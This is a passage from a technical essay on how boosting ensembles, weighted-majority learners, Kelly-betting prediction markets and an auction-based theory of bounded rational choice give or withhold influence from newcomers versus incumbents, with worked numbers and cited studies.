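Learners that are right where the others are wrong are hard to find, and the examples that remain difficult after many rounds are difficult for most learners. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, used AdaBoost to detect faces in photographs. Each learner compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, and AdaBoost chose from over 180,000 candidates. The first one it selected relies on the eyes being darker than the upper cheeks. Learners selected in early rounds had error rates between 0.1 and 0.3, while later ones had rates between 0.4 and 0.5. By the formula, a learner with an error rate of 0.10 gets a vote of 1.10, and it would take eleven learners with an error rate of 0.45 to match that.

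It is fair to give a small vote to a learner that barely beats guessing on the remaining cases. The early votes are harder to justify, because AdaBoost sets each one to suit the learners present at the time and does not revise it later. In the ten-example case, the three learners are interchangeable, yet their shares of the vote are 21%, 33% and 46%, and reversing their order of arrival would reverse the shares.

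AdaBoost can raise an early vote indirectly if a later round produces the same rule again. Once B has joined, A's error under the new weights is 0.32, so a second copy of A would add another 0.38 to A's vote. Repeats are more likely with one-question rules than with large decision trees.

### Solving again for all the votes

Kivinen and Warmuth, in *Boosting as Entropy Projection*, explain AdaBoost's reweighting as a way to make the latest learner useless on the new weights, so the next one has to learn something different. They also describe a "totally corrective" version, which recalculates all the votes to make every earlier learner useless on the new weights. They offered it mainly as a theoretical comparison. Suitable weights may not exist, and they expected it might sometimes overfit, matching quirks of the training data that do not recur elsewhere.

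LPBoost also recalculates every vote whenever a learner joins, using linear programming. An example's margin is the share of the vote for the right answer minus the share for the wrong one. LPBoost sets the votes to make the smallest margin as large as possible, with some allowance for examples that fall short. Without that allowance, A, B and C would each get a third of the vote, and the smallest margin would rise from 0.08 to 0.33. An earlier learner can lose its whole vote if later learners make it redundant.

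Akkerman, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Revisited*, tested six totally corrective methods on 20 datasets against AdaBoost and two widely used successors, XGBoost and LightGBM. Each method could build up to 100 decision trees. The table gives average results for some of the methods, including NM-Boost, a new one that puts extra emphasis on misclassified examples.

| Method | Accuracy, one-question trees | Trees in use | Accuracy, trees five questions deep | Trees in use |
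|---|---|---|---|---|
| NM-Boost | 80.8% | 23 | 83.8% | 36 |
| LPBoost | 80.1% | 19 | 83.1% | 59 |
| AdaBoost | 79.9% | 100 | 83.6% | 100 |
| XGBoost | 80.7% | 100 | 83.8% | 100 |

Recalculating the votes mostly made the ensembles smaller, with little change in accuracy. With trees ten questions deep, the methods that keep old votes fixed were significantly more accurate on 5 of the 20 datasets and significantly less accurate on one.

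Akkerman and colleagues also built ensembles of 100 trees with AdaBoost and then recalculated all the votes once, at the end. This removed many trees and slightly improved accuracy, mainly for one-question trees. But these ensembles did consistently worse than those whose votes were recalculated after each tree was added. The votes influence which examples the next learner trains on, so recalculating them at the end cannot produce the learners that better votes would have produced.

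### Shrinkage and dropout

Early dominance is more extreme in gradient boosting, which can predict numbers as well as classes. In the simplest case, each new tree predicts the error left by the sum of the earlier trees. If the target values average 50, the first tree supplies nearly all of the 50 and the rest make corrections. In *DART*, Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach (2015) measured this on the task of locating CT images along the body. The hundredth tree's average contribution was about 15 orders of magnitude smaller than the first tree's. Later trees changed the predictions for only a few images, and the ensemble was very sensitive to errors in the first tree.

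The usual remedy is shrinkage, which multiplies every new tree's output by a constant such as 0.1. The first tree then supplies 5 of the 50, the second 4.5 and the third 4.05. By this arithmetic the hundredth supplies about 1/34,000 as much as the first, which fits the gap of four orders of magnitude that Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach found with shrinkage. Shrinkage spreads the early influence over a few dozen trees, but still leaves little error for late trees to correct.

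DART, their alternative, removes a random selection of existing trees before training each new one. The new tree learns to make up for their absence. Adding the dropped trees back would then make the ensemble overshoot, so DART scales down both the dropped trees and the new one. If it dropped k trees, each of them keeps k/(k + 1) of its output, and the new tree keeps 1/(k + 1). For example, if the first tree predicts 50 and DART drops it when it is the only one, the second tree also learns to predict 50, and each then contributes 25. An existing tree therefore loses influence to the new one each time DART drops it.

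In the CT task, the late trees contributed almost as much as the early ones. Dropping no trees gives ordinary gradient boosting, while dropping all of them every time gives a random forest, in which the trees learn independently and count equally.

Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach compared DART with gradient boosting on three tasks:

- For ranking web pages, DART scored 46.70 against 46.31 on a standard measure of ranking quality. The gap between first and fifth place in a well-known ranking contest run by Yahoo! was 0.35.
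- On the CT images, DART's error with 1,000 trees was 27.98, against 29.28 for gradient boosting and 32.33 for a random forest. DART did better with 250 trees than gradient boosting did with 1,000.
- In face detection, the best DART model was right on 97.14% of images and the best gradient-boosting model on 97.07%. Gradient boosting was ahead at three of the five ensemble sizes.

*Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (2023) describes a later method, X-DART, which permanently removes the dropped trees if the new tree improves results more than they do. On two ranking datasets, 500 trees from X-DART matched 1,200 and 1,500 trees from ordinary boosting. Dropout also adds computing time, as *Geo-Semantic-Parsing* (2025) notes.

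*Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (2025) combines dropout with Boulevard, a form of boosting that averages its trees instead of adding them up. With averaging, an early tree's share shrinks each time another tree joins. Averaging also gives the method statistical guarantees, but the ensemble captures less of the pattern in the data. Dropout leaves each new tree more of the pattern to learn from and preserves the guarantees.

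### Adding and deleting members as the data change

All these methods train on a fixed set of examples, so if the world changes, votes based on old examples become outdated. Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach suggested that DART might suit changing data, because no single tree is essential and a system could regularly replace some trees with ones trained on newer examples.

Kolter and Maloof (2003) described a similar, older method in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, which extended the weighted majority algorithm to a pool whose membership changes. Every member keeps learning from new examples. At regular intervals, the algorithm cuts the weight of each member that has just made a mistake, rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and deletes members whose weights fall below a threshold. If the combined vote was also wrong, it adds a new member with a weight of 1.

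By default, scikit-multiflow, a software library for data streams, checks each member every 50 examples, halves its weight if it fails, and removes it if its weight falls below 0.01. An incumbent that starts with the top weight and fails every check while another member passes them all is removed at the seventh check, after about 350 examples. A long prior record doesn't delay its removal, because rescaling caps every weight at 1.

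The newcomer starts with the same weight as the strongest incumbent, whereas Shalizi and colleagues started newcomers at the minimum weight. This speeds up adaptation but gives a lot of weight to a member that has learned almost nothing. The algorithm limits the risk by adding members only when the whole pool fails, but one mislabelled example at a check can count as such a failure.

The 2003 experiments used two standard artificial problems whose rules change over time. The method learned the changing rules almost as well as its base algorithms learned each rule separately. *Dynamic Weighted Majority* (Kolter and Maloof, 2007) later evaluated the method on thirty datasets. It did better than single learners that kept updating, learners that stored old examples, and fixed-size ensembles with equal votes.

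### When the errors are noise

Rewarding newcomers for fixing the incumbents' errors works only if those errors are real. If someone mislabels 2% of the training examples at random and the first learner has found the true rule, it appears to be wrong on exactly those 2%, so its vote is 1.95. After reweighting, the mislabelled examples hold half of the total weight. A newcomer that also follows the true rule gets a vote of zero. But one that has memorised half of the wrong labels, and is wrong on a tenth of the other examples, has a weighted error of 0.30 and gets a vote of 0.42, even though it is wrong 11% of the time when measured against the true labels. The first learner's large, permanent vote protects the ensemble at this stage, but later rounds can add more learners that fit the noise.

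Schapire notes that the examples AdaBoost weights most heavily are often mislabelled or ambiguous, so the weights are useful for finding them. Dietterich showed in 2000 that when there are many such examples, the emphasis on them reduces accuracy.

The damage depends on how steeply the algorithm penalises an example that the ensemble gets badly wrong. According to *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009), AdaBoost's penalty grows exponentially with the size of the vote against the given label, while the penalty in the LogitBoost variant grows roughly in proportion to it. If the votes against the label exceed those for it by 5, AdaBoost's penalty is about 148 and LogitBoost's is about 5.

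LogitBoost handles noise better, but Long and Servedio proved in 2008 that random label noise can make any boosting algorithm with a convex penalty fail. A convex penalty is one that never levels off as an example gets worse. Their proof constructs particular datasets where this happens, but later papers often state the result more broadly. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) quotes one that calls every method with a convex penalty "inherently ill-suited to random label noise", which is a much stronger claim than the worst-case result Long and Servedio proved.

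Freund's BrownBoost uses a penalty that levels off, so it puts little weight on examples that seem too hard to classify. Experiments in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) support the claim that this overcomes random label noise. The drawback is that a newcomer able to solve those hard cases would get little credit.

Forecasting has the same difficulty even when every outcome is recorded correctly. If a well-informed forecaster answers "yes" to 100 questions that each have an 80% chance of resolving "yes", about 20 answers will be wrong by chance. AdaBoost's reweighting would put half the weight on those 20 questions. An equally well-informed newcomer would then have a weighted error of 0.50, the same as the average coin-tosser. In a large enough crowd, some coin-tossers would beat 0.50 by luck and get a vote. It is safer to measure how much each newcomer improves the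 combined forecast on fresh questions.

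## Prediction markets in which past winnings set the weight

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 60 cents serves as a forecast that the event has a 60% chance of happening. Traders who think the chance is higher buy, those who think it is lower bet against the event, and those who agree with the price have no reason to trade. Money therefore tends to flow to traders whose forecasts are more accurate than the price. They can then place larger bets and move later prices further, so past winnings act as weight.

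### Kelly betting

How much influence a dollar brings depends on how traders choose their stakes. Someone who wanted the highest expected profit would bet everything on every favourable contract, and would almost certainly go bankrupt in the end. The Kelly rule, from a 1956 paper by J. Kelly, picks the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. If the price is m and the trader believes the chance is p, with p above m, the rule is to spend a fraction

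(p − m)/(1 − m)

of all wealth on the contract. A trader with $100 who believes 70% when the price is 50 cents spends $40 on 80 contracts, and ends up with $140 if the event happens and $60 if it does not. In general, the rule multiplies wealth by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it does not. The same two factors apply to traders who bet against the event.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what happens if everyone bets this way. They assume that no money enters or leaves the market and that traders ignore their own effect on the price. Let wᵢ be trader i's share of all the money and pᵢ that trader's belief. If the event happens, each share becomes wᵢpᵢ/m. The shares must still add up to one, so

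m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The price is therefore the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Wealth also moves according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. Suppose an observer treated wᵢ as the probability that trader i has the right forecast. After the event happens, the observer would revise that probability to wᵢpᵢ/m, which equals the trader's new share of the money.

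The third result concerns accuracy under logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 70% loses 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. If the market's total loss is L and trader i's is Lᵢ, the trader's share grows from wᵢ to wᵢ × exp(L − Lᵢ). No trader can hold more than all the money, so

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

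A trader who starts with 0.1% of the money can beat the market by at most 6.9 in total, regardless of the outcomes or how many rounds they play. This market is the Hedge algorithm with a learning rate of 1, so it has the same long memory.

### A small stake and a bad record

Suppose the true chance is 70% in every round, the incumbents always say 50%, and a newcomer says 70%. The newcomer's wealth relative to theirs rises by a factor of 1.4 when the event happens and falls by a factor of 0.6 when it does not. On average, the logarithm of that ratio grows by

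0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082

per round. (Units of natural logarithm are called nats.) A newcomer with 0.1% of the money faces odds of 999 to 1, whose logarithm is 6.9, and so needs about 84 rounds to hold half the wealth. Starting from one millionth takes about 168 rounds. A stake a thousand times smaller only doubles the time.

Luck can easily shift the 84 rounds by 40 in either direction. The size of the newcomer's advantage matters much more than the stake. If the true probability is 55% and the newcomer forecasts 55% while the incumbents forecast 50%, the gain falls to 0.005 per round, and the climb from 0.1% takes nearly 1,400 rounds. An equally good newcomer who makes the same forecasts as the incumbents stays at 0.1% forever. That doesn't harm the price, but it completely fails the entry test from the first section.

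A trader with a long record of losses takes far longer to gain influence than one who starts with a small stake. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth, one always says 50% and the other always says 70%, and the true chance is 50% for 1,000 rounds. The second trader loses 0.087 nats per round and ends up with about 10⁻³⁸ of the total wealth. If the true chance then changes to 70%, this trader needs about 1,060 rounds to match the other's wealth. If the first period had lasted 10,000 rounds, the trader would need 10,600. Bringing in fresh money equal to just one millionth of the market's wealth would cut the wait to 168 rounds.

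### Fractional Kelly betting

Many gamblers find the full Kelly stake too risky and bet a fixed fraction of it, such as a fifth. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting a fraction λ of the Kelly stake is the same as betting the full Kelly stake on a belief of λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is the trader's own probability and m is the market price. Traders have good reason to defer to the crowd, since the plain average of all forecasts in an online contest called ProbabilitySports beat 99.7% of the participants.

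Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with equal wealth and random fixed beliefs, who bet for 150 rounds on an event with a true chance of 50%. With full Kelly betting, the price closely followed the event's frequency so far. With λ = 0.2, wealth stayed more spread out, and the price remained volatile and closely followed a discounted frequency, in which each round counts 0.96 times as much as the next. The researchers chose 0.96 by hand to fit that one run. This discount implies that a result loses half its influence in 17 rounds, and that the price is about as noisy as an average of 49 rounds.

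Fractional betting resembles forgetting, but it doesn't limit how far a trader can fall. In the two-trader example with λ = 0.2, the worse trader eventually loses only 0.003 nats per round, and later gains 0.029 per round while its share is still small. Losses slow down much more than gains do, so recovery is faster. But recovery still takes longer after a longer losing run, and a good newcomer with a small stake takes about three times as long to rise as it would with full betting. The table gives the approximate number of rounds, ignoring luck, that the trader who says 70% needs to reach half the wealth once the truth is 70%.

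| Betting rule | From a 0.1% share | After 1,000 losing rounds | After 10,000 losing rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 84 | 1,060 | 10,600 |
| Fractional Kelly, λ = 0.2 | 270 | 210 | 1,200 |
| Full Kelly with a 1% wealth tax | at most 65 | at most 65 | at most 65 |

Small stakes can also make the price more accurate. Kets, Pennock and colleagues study how wealth and prices develop under full and fractional Kelly betting when traders disagree, in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the only two traders estimate it at 60% and 90%. Under full Kelly betting, the first trader ends up with nearly all the money because 60% is closer to the truth, and the price settles at 60%. With small enough stakes, the second trader gains whenever the price is too low and the first gains whenever it is too high, so both keep some wealth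 and the price hovers around 70%.

### A wealth tax that reproduces fixed share

The last row of the table adds a tax. After each round, the market takes a fixed fraction of every trader's wealth and divides the proceeds equally. Kelly betting updates traders' wealth in the same way that Hedge updates experts' weights under logarithmic loss with a learning rate of 1, multiplying each by the probability given to the outcome and then rescaling. The tax adds the sharing step, which makes the market exactly equivalent to fixed share. With two traders and a tax of 1%, neither can fall below 0.5% of the total wealth. From there, a trader with an advantage of 0.082 nats per round catches up in about 65 rounds, however long the other has led.

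The equivalence holds only if traders bet as they would without the tax. A trader who expects the payout can treat it as extra wealth and bet more. Real traders could also withdraw their money before the tax is due, or open extra accounts to collect several payouts. Algorithms that share weight among a fixed list of experts don't have these problems.

### Which learners survive

The traders so far have had fixed beliefs, but Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) let them learn in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*. In their model, a trader survives if its share of wealth stays above some positive level, and vanishes if the share tends to zero. They define a trader's regret as how far the logarithm of its wealth falls short of what the best fixed way of dividing its bets would have achieved, and prove that a trader survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a constant.

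This is much stricter than the usual standard for a good learning algorithm. If one trader's regret exceeds another's by ln T after T rounds, the average shortfall over 10,000 rounds is less than 0.001 per round. Yet if the two started with equal wealth, the worse trader ends with one ten-thousandth of the other's, so a forecaster who is almost as good as the leader can lose nearly all influence.

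A Bayesian trader, who starts with a list of possible probabilities and revises their weights by Bayes' rule, has constant expected regret if the list includes the true probability. Such a trader drives out learners whose regret keeps growing, even if they become steadily more accurate. But if no probability on the list is exactly right, even if one is close, any learner whose average regret tends to zero eventually drives out the Bayesian.

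A more accurate competitor can take a long time to overtake a slightly wrong Bayesian. In one simulation, the true probability was 70%, and the closest value the Bayesian considered was 80%. The competitor considered the right value but took longer to settle on it. The Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds, although the competitor held almost everything in the second half of the million-round run. Against a competitor with constant regret, the expected survival time of a slightly wrong Bayesian is at most of order 1/ε², where ε is the error in its best hypothesis. Halving the error therefore makes this upper bound about four times as long.

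Early advantages can also last forever. Easley and colleagues simulated two Bayesian agents, one with three hypotheses, including the true one, and the other with the same three plus a fourth. Each began with equal belief in all its hypotheses, so the first gave the truth a weight of 1/3 and the second 1/4. Both learn the truth and survive, but their wealth settles at a ratio of 4 to 3 in favor of the first. After the first phase they make nearly identical forecasts, so neither can win back wealth from the other.

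The Bayesian's own hypotheses can lock in too, as experts do under Hedge, so a single change in the true probability can make regret grow in proportion to time. Easley and colleagues propose adding 1/t² to the weight of every hypothesis in round t, then rescaling. This is inflation with equal issue, at a rate that falls over time. After 1,000 rounds, the smallest weight is about one millionth, and a newly correct hypothesis with an advantage of 0.082 nats needs about 168 rounds to recover. After a million rounds, it needs about 336. Because the additions shrink so fast, regret stays constant if the true probability never changes. If it changes a fixed number of times, regret grows only with the logarithm of time.

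### When traders do not follow Kelly

A good forecaster who stakes too much can lose all influence. Someone who correctly believes each bet has a 70% chance of winning, but stakes everything each time, has a 2.8% chance of still having money after ten rounds. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that a Kelly bettor with a worse forecasting record can then accumulate wealth, and they suggest that markets offer Kelly betting as an explicit option.

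Winning does not increase a trader's influence if all traders have constant absolute risk aversion, which means they stake the same amount however rich they become. The price is then a weighted geometric average of their beliefs, with weights that depend on their appetite for risk rather than their wealth.

### Profits on Polymarket

Polymarket, the largest prediction market by trading volume, settles trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can reconstruct each account's gains and losses. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analyses 588 million trades worth $67 billion. Among users in profit, the top 1% took 76.5% of the gains. Performance persisted modestly from month to month, but the researchers warn that this may reflect sample selection rather than skill. Their data, published as *Polymarket Users* (2026), run from November 2022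 to March 2026 and count the current value of open positions as profit or loss.

Concentration alone cannot show that the winners are skilled, because a few large, lucky bets can also produce it. Whether winners keep winning is better evidence. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) followed about 1,100 wallets they identified as promising. A wallet that made a profit one week had 2.63 times the odds of a profit the next week. Using the previous week's result to predict the next improved the Brier score from 0.249 to 0.231. When they excluded wallets whose profit the previous week was exactly zero, the score improved only from 0.248 to 0.246.

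*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a test that gives stronger evidence of skill in a small minority of accounts. The test classed 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners and 29.0% as lucky winners, whose profits were not statistically significant. The 3.14% figure is weak evidence by itself, because a 5% significance threshold can misclassify that many unskilled accounts as skilled. But 44% of the accounts classed as skilled on one set of events were classed as skilled again on another set, compared with roughly 10% of skilled managers in studies of mutual funds.

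*Whether Is Not When* (2026) separates bets on when an event will happen from bets on whether it will happen. Of the accounts with significant timing profits in the earlier half of the data, 22.5% had them again in the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts. The researchers estimate that almost no account had real skill at betting on whether an event would happen. Adding the skilled accounts' trades to current prices did not improve predictions of events, though the prices may already have reflected what those traders knew.

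Even lasting profits may come from something other than good forecasts. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders mostly used limit orders, which offer to trade at a set price and wait for someone to accept. Unsuccessful traders used market orders, which take the best available price immediately. In a paper by Joshua Della Vedova, summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, the more accurate traders were not more profitable, usually because they bought after the price already reflected the news. Offering prices doesn't guarantee a profit, though. The biggest losers also act as market makers, who continually offer to trade, according to Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), which reports a discussion with three of Akey's team.

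### Money from outside

The theory takes the initial shares of wealth as given and explains how they change. In a real market, traders can add money at any time, and a dollar from a salary moves the price as much as a dollar won by forecasting. In the example where the true probability is 70%, increasing a small stake tenfold has the same effect as about 28 rounds of better forecasts, because ln 10 divided by 0.082 is 28. An incumbent who keeps forecasting 50% could offset its typical losses by adding about 9% to its wealth each round. A successful trader who withdraws and spends the winnings gives up the weight they would have brought.

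Deposits on Polymarket are very unequal. In the markets on one tournament of the video game Dota 2, the top 1% of accounts supplied 72.8% of the $182 million deposited, according to Finance Magnates' *Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less Than Trading the Odds*. Some of that money may have come from earlier winnings, but the deposit figures don't show how much. By contrast, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that the typical user made 46 trades in six weeks, averaging $6.50 each.

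Traders with large stakes do not necessarily have long records either. Across more than 3.1 million wallets, *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that only three of the 100 that traded the most money were also among the 100 that traded in the most events. On the rival exchange Kalshi, however, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the 0.2% of users with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 78.7% of the volume in election markets. As a group, they earned 1.5% on the money they traded, while users who made a single trade lost 55.9%.

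In copy trading, followers automatically repeat a successful wallet's trades, which gives that wallet more influence than its own money would buy. Jia and Sun built such a system and found little benefit for the followers. In a simulation with 283 purchases, it made a profit of $44, but a single trade earned $56 and the rest lost money overall. With real money, 20 purchases costing about $20 in total lost $3. In 13 of the 20, the follower paid a higher price than the copied wallet had.

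## A theory of rational choice that gives every hypothesis a recurring allowance

In a prediction market, even a trader with very little money finds out whether its bets were right. If traders instead compete to choose an action, only the chosen action produces a result to learn from. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that makes its decisions through such a competition and gives every competitor a small recurring allowance, so that none is shut out for good.

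This theory of rational choice is meant for agents with limited computing power. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent can work out every mathematical fact. Suppose an agent must choose between 0.6 for certain and a bet that pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Under standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. If nobody can predict such digits better than by guessing, it makes sense to take the 0.6, and an agent can learn this from a long series of similar choices.

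### Promises, bids and wealth

In each round, the agent picks one of several options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. Each hypothesis has a wealth, which starts at zero. In every round,

1. each hypothesis bids its promise, or all its wealth if it has less than that,
2. the agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder,
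3. the winner pays its bid and receives the reward, and
4. every hypothesis receives its allowance for that round.

For example, a hypothesis with a wealth of 2 that promises 0.6 and wins has 2.2 afterwards if the reward is 0.8, or 1.7 if it is 0.3, plus the allowance in either case. Hypotheses therefore gain wealth by delivering more than they bid. The winner has all the weight in its round. Wealth above 1 doesn't raise a bid, because no promise can exceed 1, but it lets a hypothesis keep winning through a longer run of broken promises.

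Without an allowance, one piece of bad luck could permanently exclude a better hypothesis. Suppose every hypothesis starts with wealth of 1 and gets no allowance. The incumbent promises 0.5 and always delivers it, so its wealth never changes. A newcomer's advice yields 1 in 80% of rounds and 0 in the rest, and it promises 0.75. It wins the first auction, but one time in five it earns nothing and has 0.25 left. It can then never outbid the incumbent's 0.5, and the agent loses an average of 0.3 per round.

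### Why the allowance works

Oesterheld and colleagues require that each hypothesis's total allowance grow without limit over time, and that the combined allowance of all hypotheses, averaged over rounds, tend to zero.

The first condition guarantees retesting. If a hypothesis kept promising more than the winning bid but won only finitely many times, it would spend nothing after its last win, so the allowance would eventually lift its wealth above 1. It could then bid its full promise and would win the next time that promise was the highest, which contradicts the assumption that it had already won for the last time.

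The agent can keep rejecting a hypothesis only if the evidence against it keeps growing. If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid but loses, it had too little wealth to bid what it promised, so its wealth was below 1. It must have lost the rest of its allowance in tests. Its total allowance grows without limit, so these losses must too if the agent keeps rejecting it.

The second condition keeps the agent's expectations realistic. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. Hypotheses receive money only from allowances and rewards, spend it only on bids, and cannot go into debt, so total bids cannot exceed total rewards by more than the total allowance. The average overestimate per round therefore tends to zero or below.

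The same bound limits how much reward the agent loses to testing. If some hypothesis promises 0.6 and always delivers it, the winning bid never falls below 0.6 once that hypothesis has the funds to bid. Apart from the first rounds, the agent's total reward then falls short of 0.6 times the number of rounds by no more than the total allowance.

### Why the theory does not use regret

Algorithms that combine expert advice aim for low regret, which requires knowing what reward the other options would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this requirement because those rewards can depend on the agent's own choice. In one example, a safe option gives a reward of 0.5. A second option gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this situation, and 0 if it doesn't.

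An agent that always takes the safe option earns 0.5 per round, the most it can get, but its regret is also 0.5 per round because the second option would have given 1 every time. An agent that alternates between the two has a regret of only 0.25, because either option alone would have averaged 0.5, but it also earns only 0.25. The auction avoids this problem by comparing the rewards each hypothesis promises only with rewards the agent actually received.

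### How long a hypothesis waits

The paper's example of an allowance pays hypothesis i the amount

A(n, i) = 1/(n i²)

in round n. The first hypothesis on the list gets 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and the tenth gets a hundredth of that. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the first condition holds. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is only about 1.645, so all hypotheses together receive 1.645/n in round n, and the second condition holds too.

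After a million rounds, the first hypothesis has received about 14.4, the tenth about 0.14, and all of them together about 23.7, or 0.000024 per round. This total is very small, but later hypotheses must wait extremely long to accumulate much. The tenth needs about 1.5 × 10⁴³ rounds to receive a total of 1, whereas a computer that had played a billion rounds per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶.

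A hypothesis that runs out of money in round t will have received a further c by about round t × exp(c i²). The table shows how long it takes to receive 0.5, which is enough to compete with an incumbent that bids just under 0.5.

| Place on the list | Total received after a million rounds | Round by which it has received 0.5 more, if it had nothing at round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 | 1,650 |
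| 2 | 3.6 | 7,400 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 90,000 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 270 million |
| 10 | 0.14 | 5 × 10²⁴ |

The designer fixes the order of the list before any evidence arrives, so a high position gives a hypothesis an early advantage regardless of its track record. Even the first hypothesis takes longer to build up the same amount as the system ages. If it has nothing at round 1,000, it needs about 650 more rounds to receive 0.5 in total, and at round 1,000,000 it needs about 650,000. Hedge has the same defect, because a hypothesis that improves late takes about as long to catch up as the incumbent led. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit.

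Other allowances satisfy both conditions with much shorter waits. If hypothesis i receives 1/(√n i²) in round n, the tenth hypothesis has received a total of 1 after about 2,600 rounds. But the allowances across all hypotheses then total about 3,290 over a million rounds, or 0.0033 per round, roughly 140 times as much as before. The waits also still lengthen over time. If the tenth hypothesis runs out of money at round one million, it needs about 51,000 more rounds to receive 0.5. If it runs out at round 100 million, it needs about 500,000.

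The designer can keep the wait constant only by giving up the second condition. Giving each of 100 hypotheses an allowance of 0.0001 per round lets any of them recover 0.5 within 5,000 rounds, no matter how long the system has been running. But the agent may then overestimate its rewards by up to 0.01 per round forever.

### Savings and unfair tests

The allowance helps newcomers, but it doesn't remove an incumbent whose advice has become worse. Suppose an incumbent bids 0.5 and delivers 0.6 for 10,000 rounds, which earns it 1,000. Its advice then becomes worth only 0.5, but it raises its bid to 1. No rival can bid more than 1, so the incumbent can stay in charge for about 2,000 rounds, losing 0.5 per round until its savings run out. This does not violate the bound on overestimation, since the earlier underestimates cancel the later overestimates. Competition makes it less likely that an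 incumbent saves this much, because a rival with the same advice could bid 0.59 and take over long before then.

Frequent tests are also of little use if they are run under unusual conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two agents who meet their standard can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player always gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In their construction, the agents cooperate in most rounds and test hypotheses only in the rest, when the other player defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting promises the high reward for defecting against a cooperator, but it fails because the agent tests it only against a defector.

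In this game the biased tests protect a good outcome. But the same proof covers almost any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee for themselves, including some that both would gladly exchange for another. An agent can therefore retest every promising hypothesis forever and still remain in a poor arrangement. (The auction is only one way to meet the standard, and this construction doesn't use it.)

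### Why logical induction needs only one payment

The auction was inspired partly by logical induction, a method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It runs a prediction market whose traders are computer programs. They join one after another from a list of all programs that run reasonably fast, each with a limited budget.

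A simple version admits one trader a day and gives the nth trader $1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the endowments never total more than $1. The twentieth trader gets about half a millionth of a dollar. If it bets by the Kelly rule and has the same advantage of 0.082 nats per round as the newcomer in the previous section, it holds half the wealth after about 177 rounds. Each later place on the list adds only about 8 rounds, so the hundredth trader needs about 850.

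One tiny payment is enough here because even the smallest bet adds to a trader's record. In the auction, a hypothesis with half a millionth of a dollar would never beat a bid of 0.5, so it would produce no results.

Even if each trader gets only a single endowment, a strategy that becomes right later can still gain influence after a trader using it has lost nearly everything. This is because the list also contains programs that do nothing until, say, day 1,000 and then follow the same strategy with their money intact. The drawback is the computing power needed to run every trader every day, including those with almost no money, whereas an auction can skip hypotheses that are too poor to bid.

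### When a rich trader can choose the goal

No hypothesis in the auction can change what counts as a reward. A model of the mind discussed on an online forum lacks this protection. Its internal traders earn money by predicting what the mind will observe and by choosing actions that bring reward. They spend this money on control over the next actions and on votes about which outcomes the mind should find rewarding.

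One participant objected that a rich trader could stay rich by voting for rewards that are easy for it to earn. The model's author replied that easy rewards would attract other bidders and drive up the price of control, so the rich trader would have to reward something that only it could do. The participant still thought that a trader with most of the money could pick a task that everyone performs perfectly, keep investing in it, and "reign forever".

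The participant suggested occasionally trying other traders at random, or giving money to traders at random, but disliked both remedies and saw no other real solution. The author doubted that any rule could prevent the problem entirely, because an agent may come to expect severe punishment for exploring and then almost never explore.

Random trials also spread tests more thinly across hypotheses than an allowance does. If an agent picks one of 100 hypotheses at random in 1% of rounds, it tries each about once every 10,000 rounds, even those that promise less than the incumbent already delivers. With an allowance, a hypothesis wins a test only if it promises more than the others can bid, and it keeps its money until it wins.

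The author also suggested making each extra vote more expensive, for instance through quadratic voting, where the total price rises with the square of the number of votes. If one trader has $9,900 and a hundred others have $1 each, the rich trader holds 99% of the money but can buy only about 99 votes, while the others can buy 100 between them. The participant agreed that this would help but noted that it would also slow down good new ideas. It would fail completely if the rich trader could split its money among many identities.

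Gifts and random trials do little if the incumbent has already chosen the test. A newcomer with enough money can win control, but if everyone performs perfectly on the test, it can only equal the incumbent. The participant also argued that real learning needs a fixed reward that the internal bargaining cannot alter. The author preferred to model this reward as a permanent subsidy to certain traders, like a built-in concern for social status in people. A subsidised trader could still lose a vote, so a fixed reward gives stronger protection.

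### Credit for results a newcomer never had

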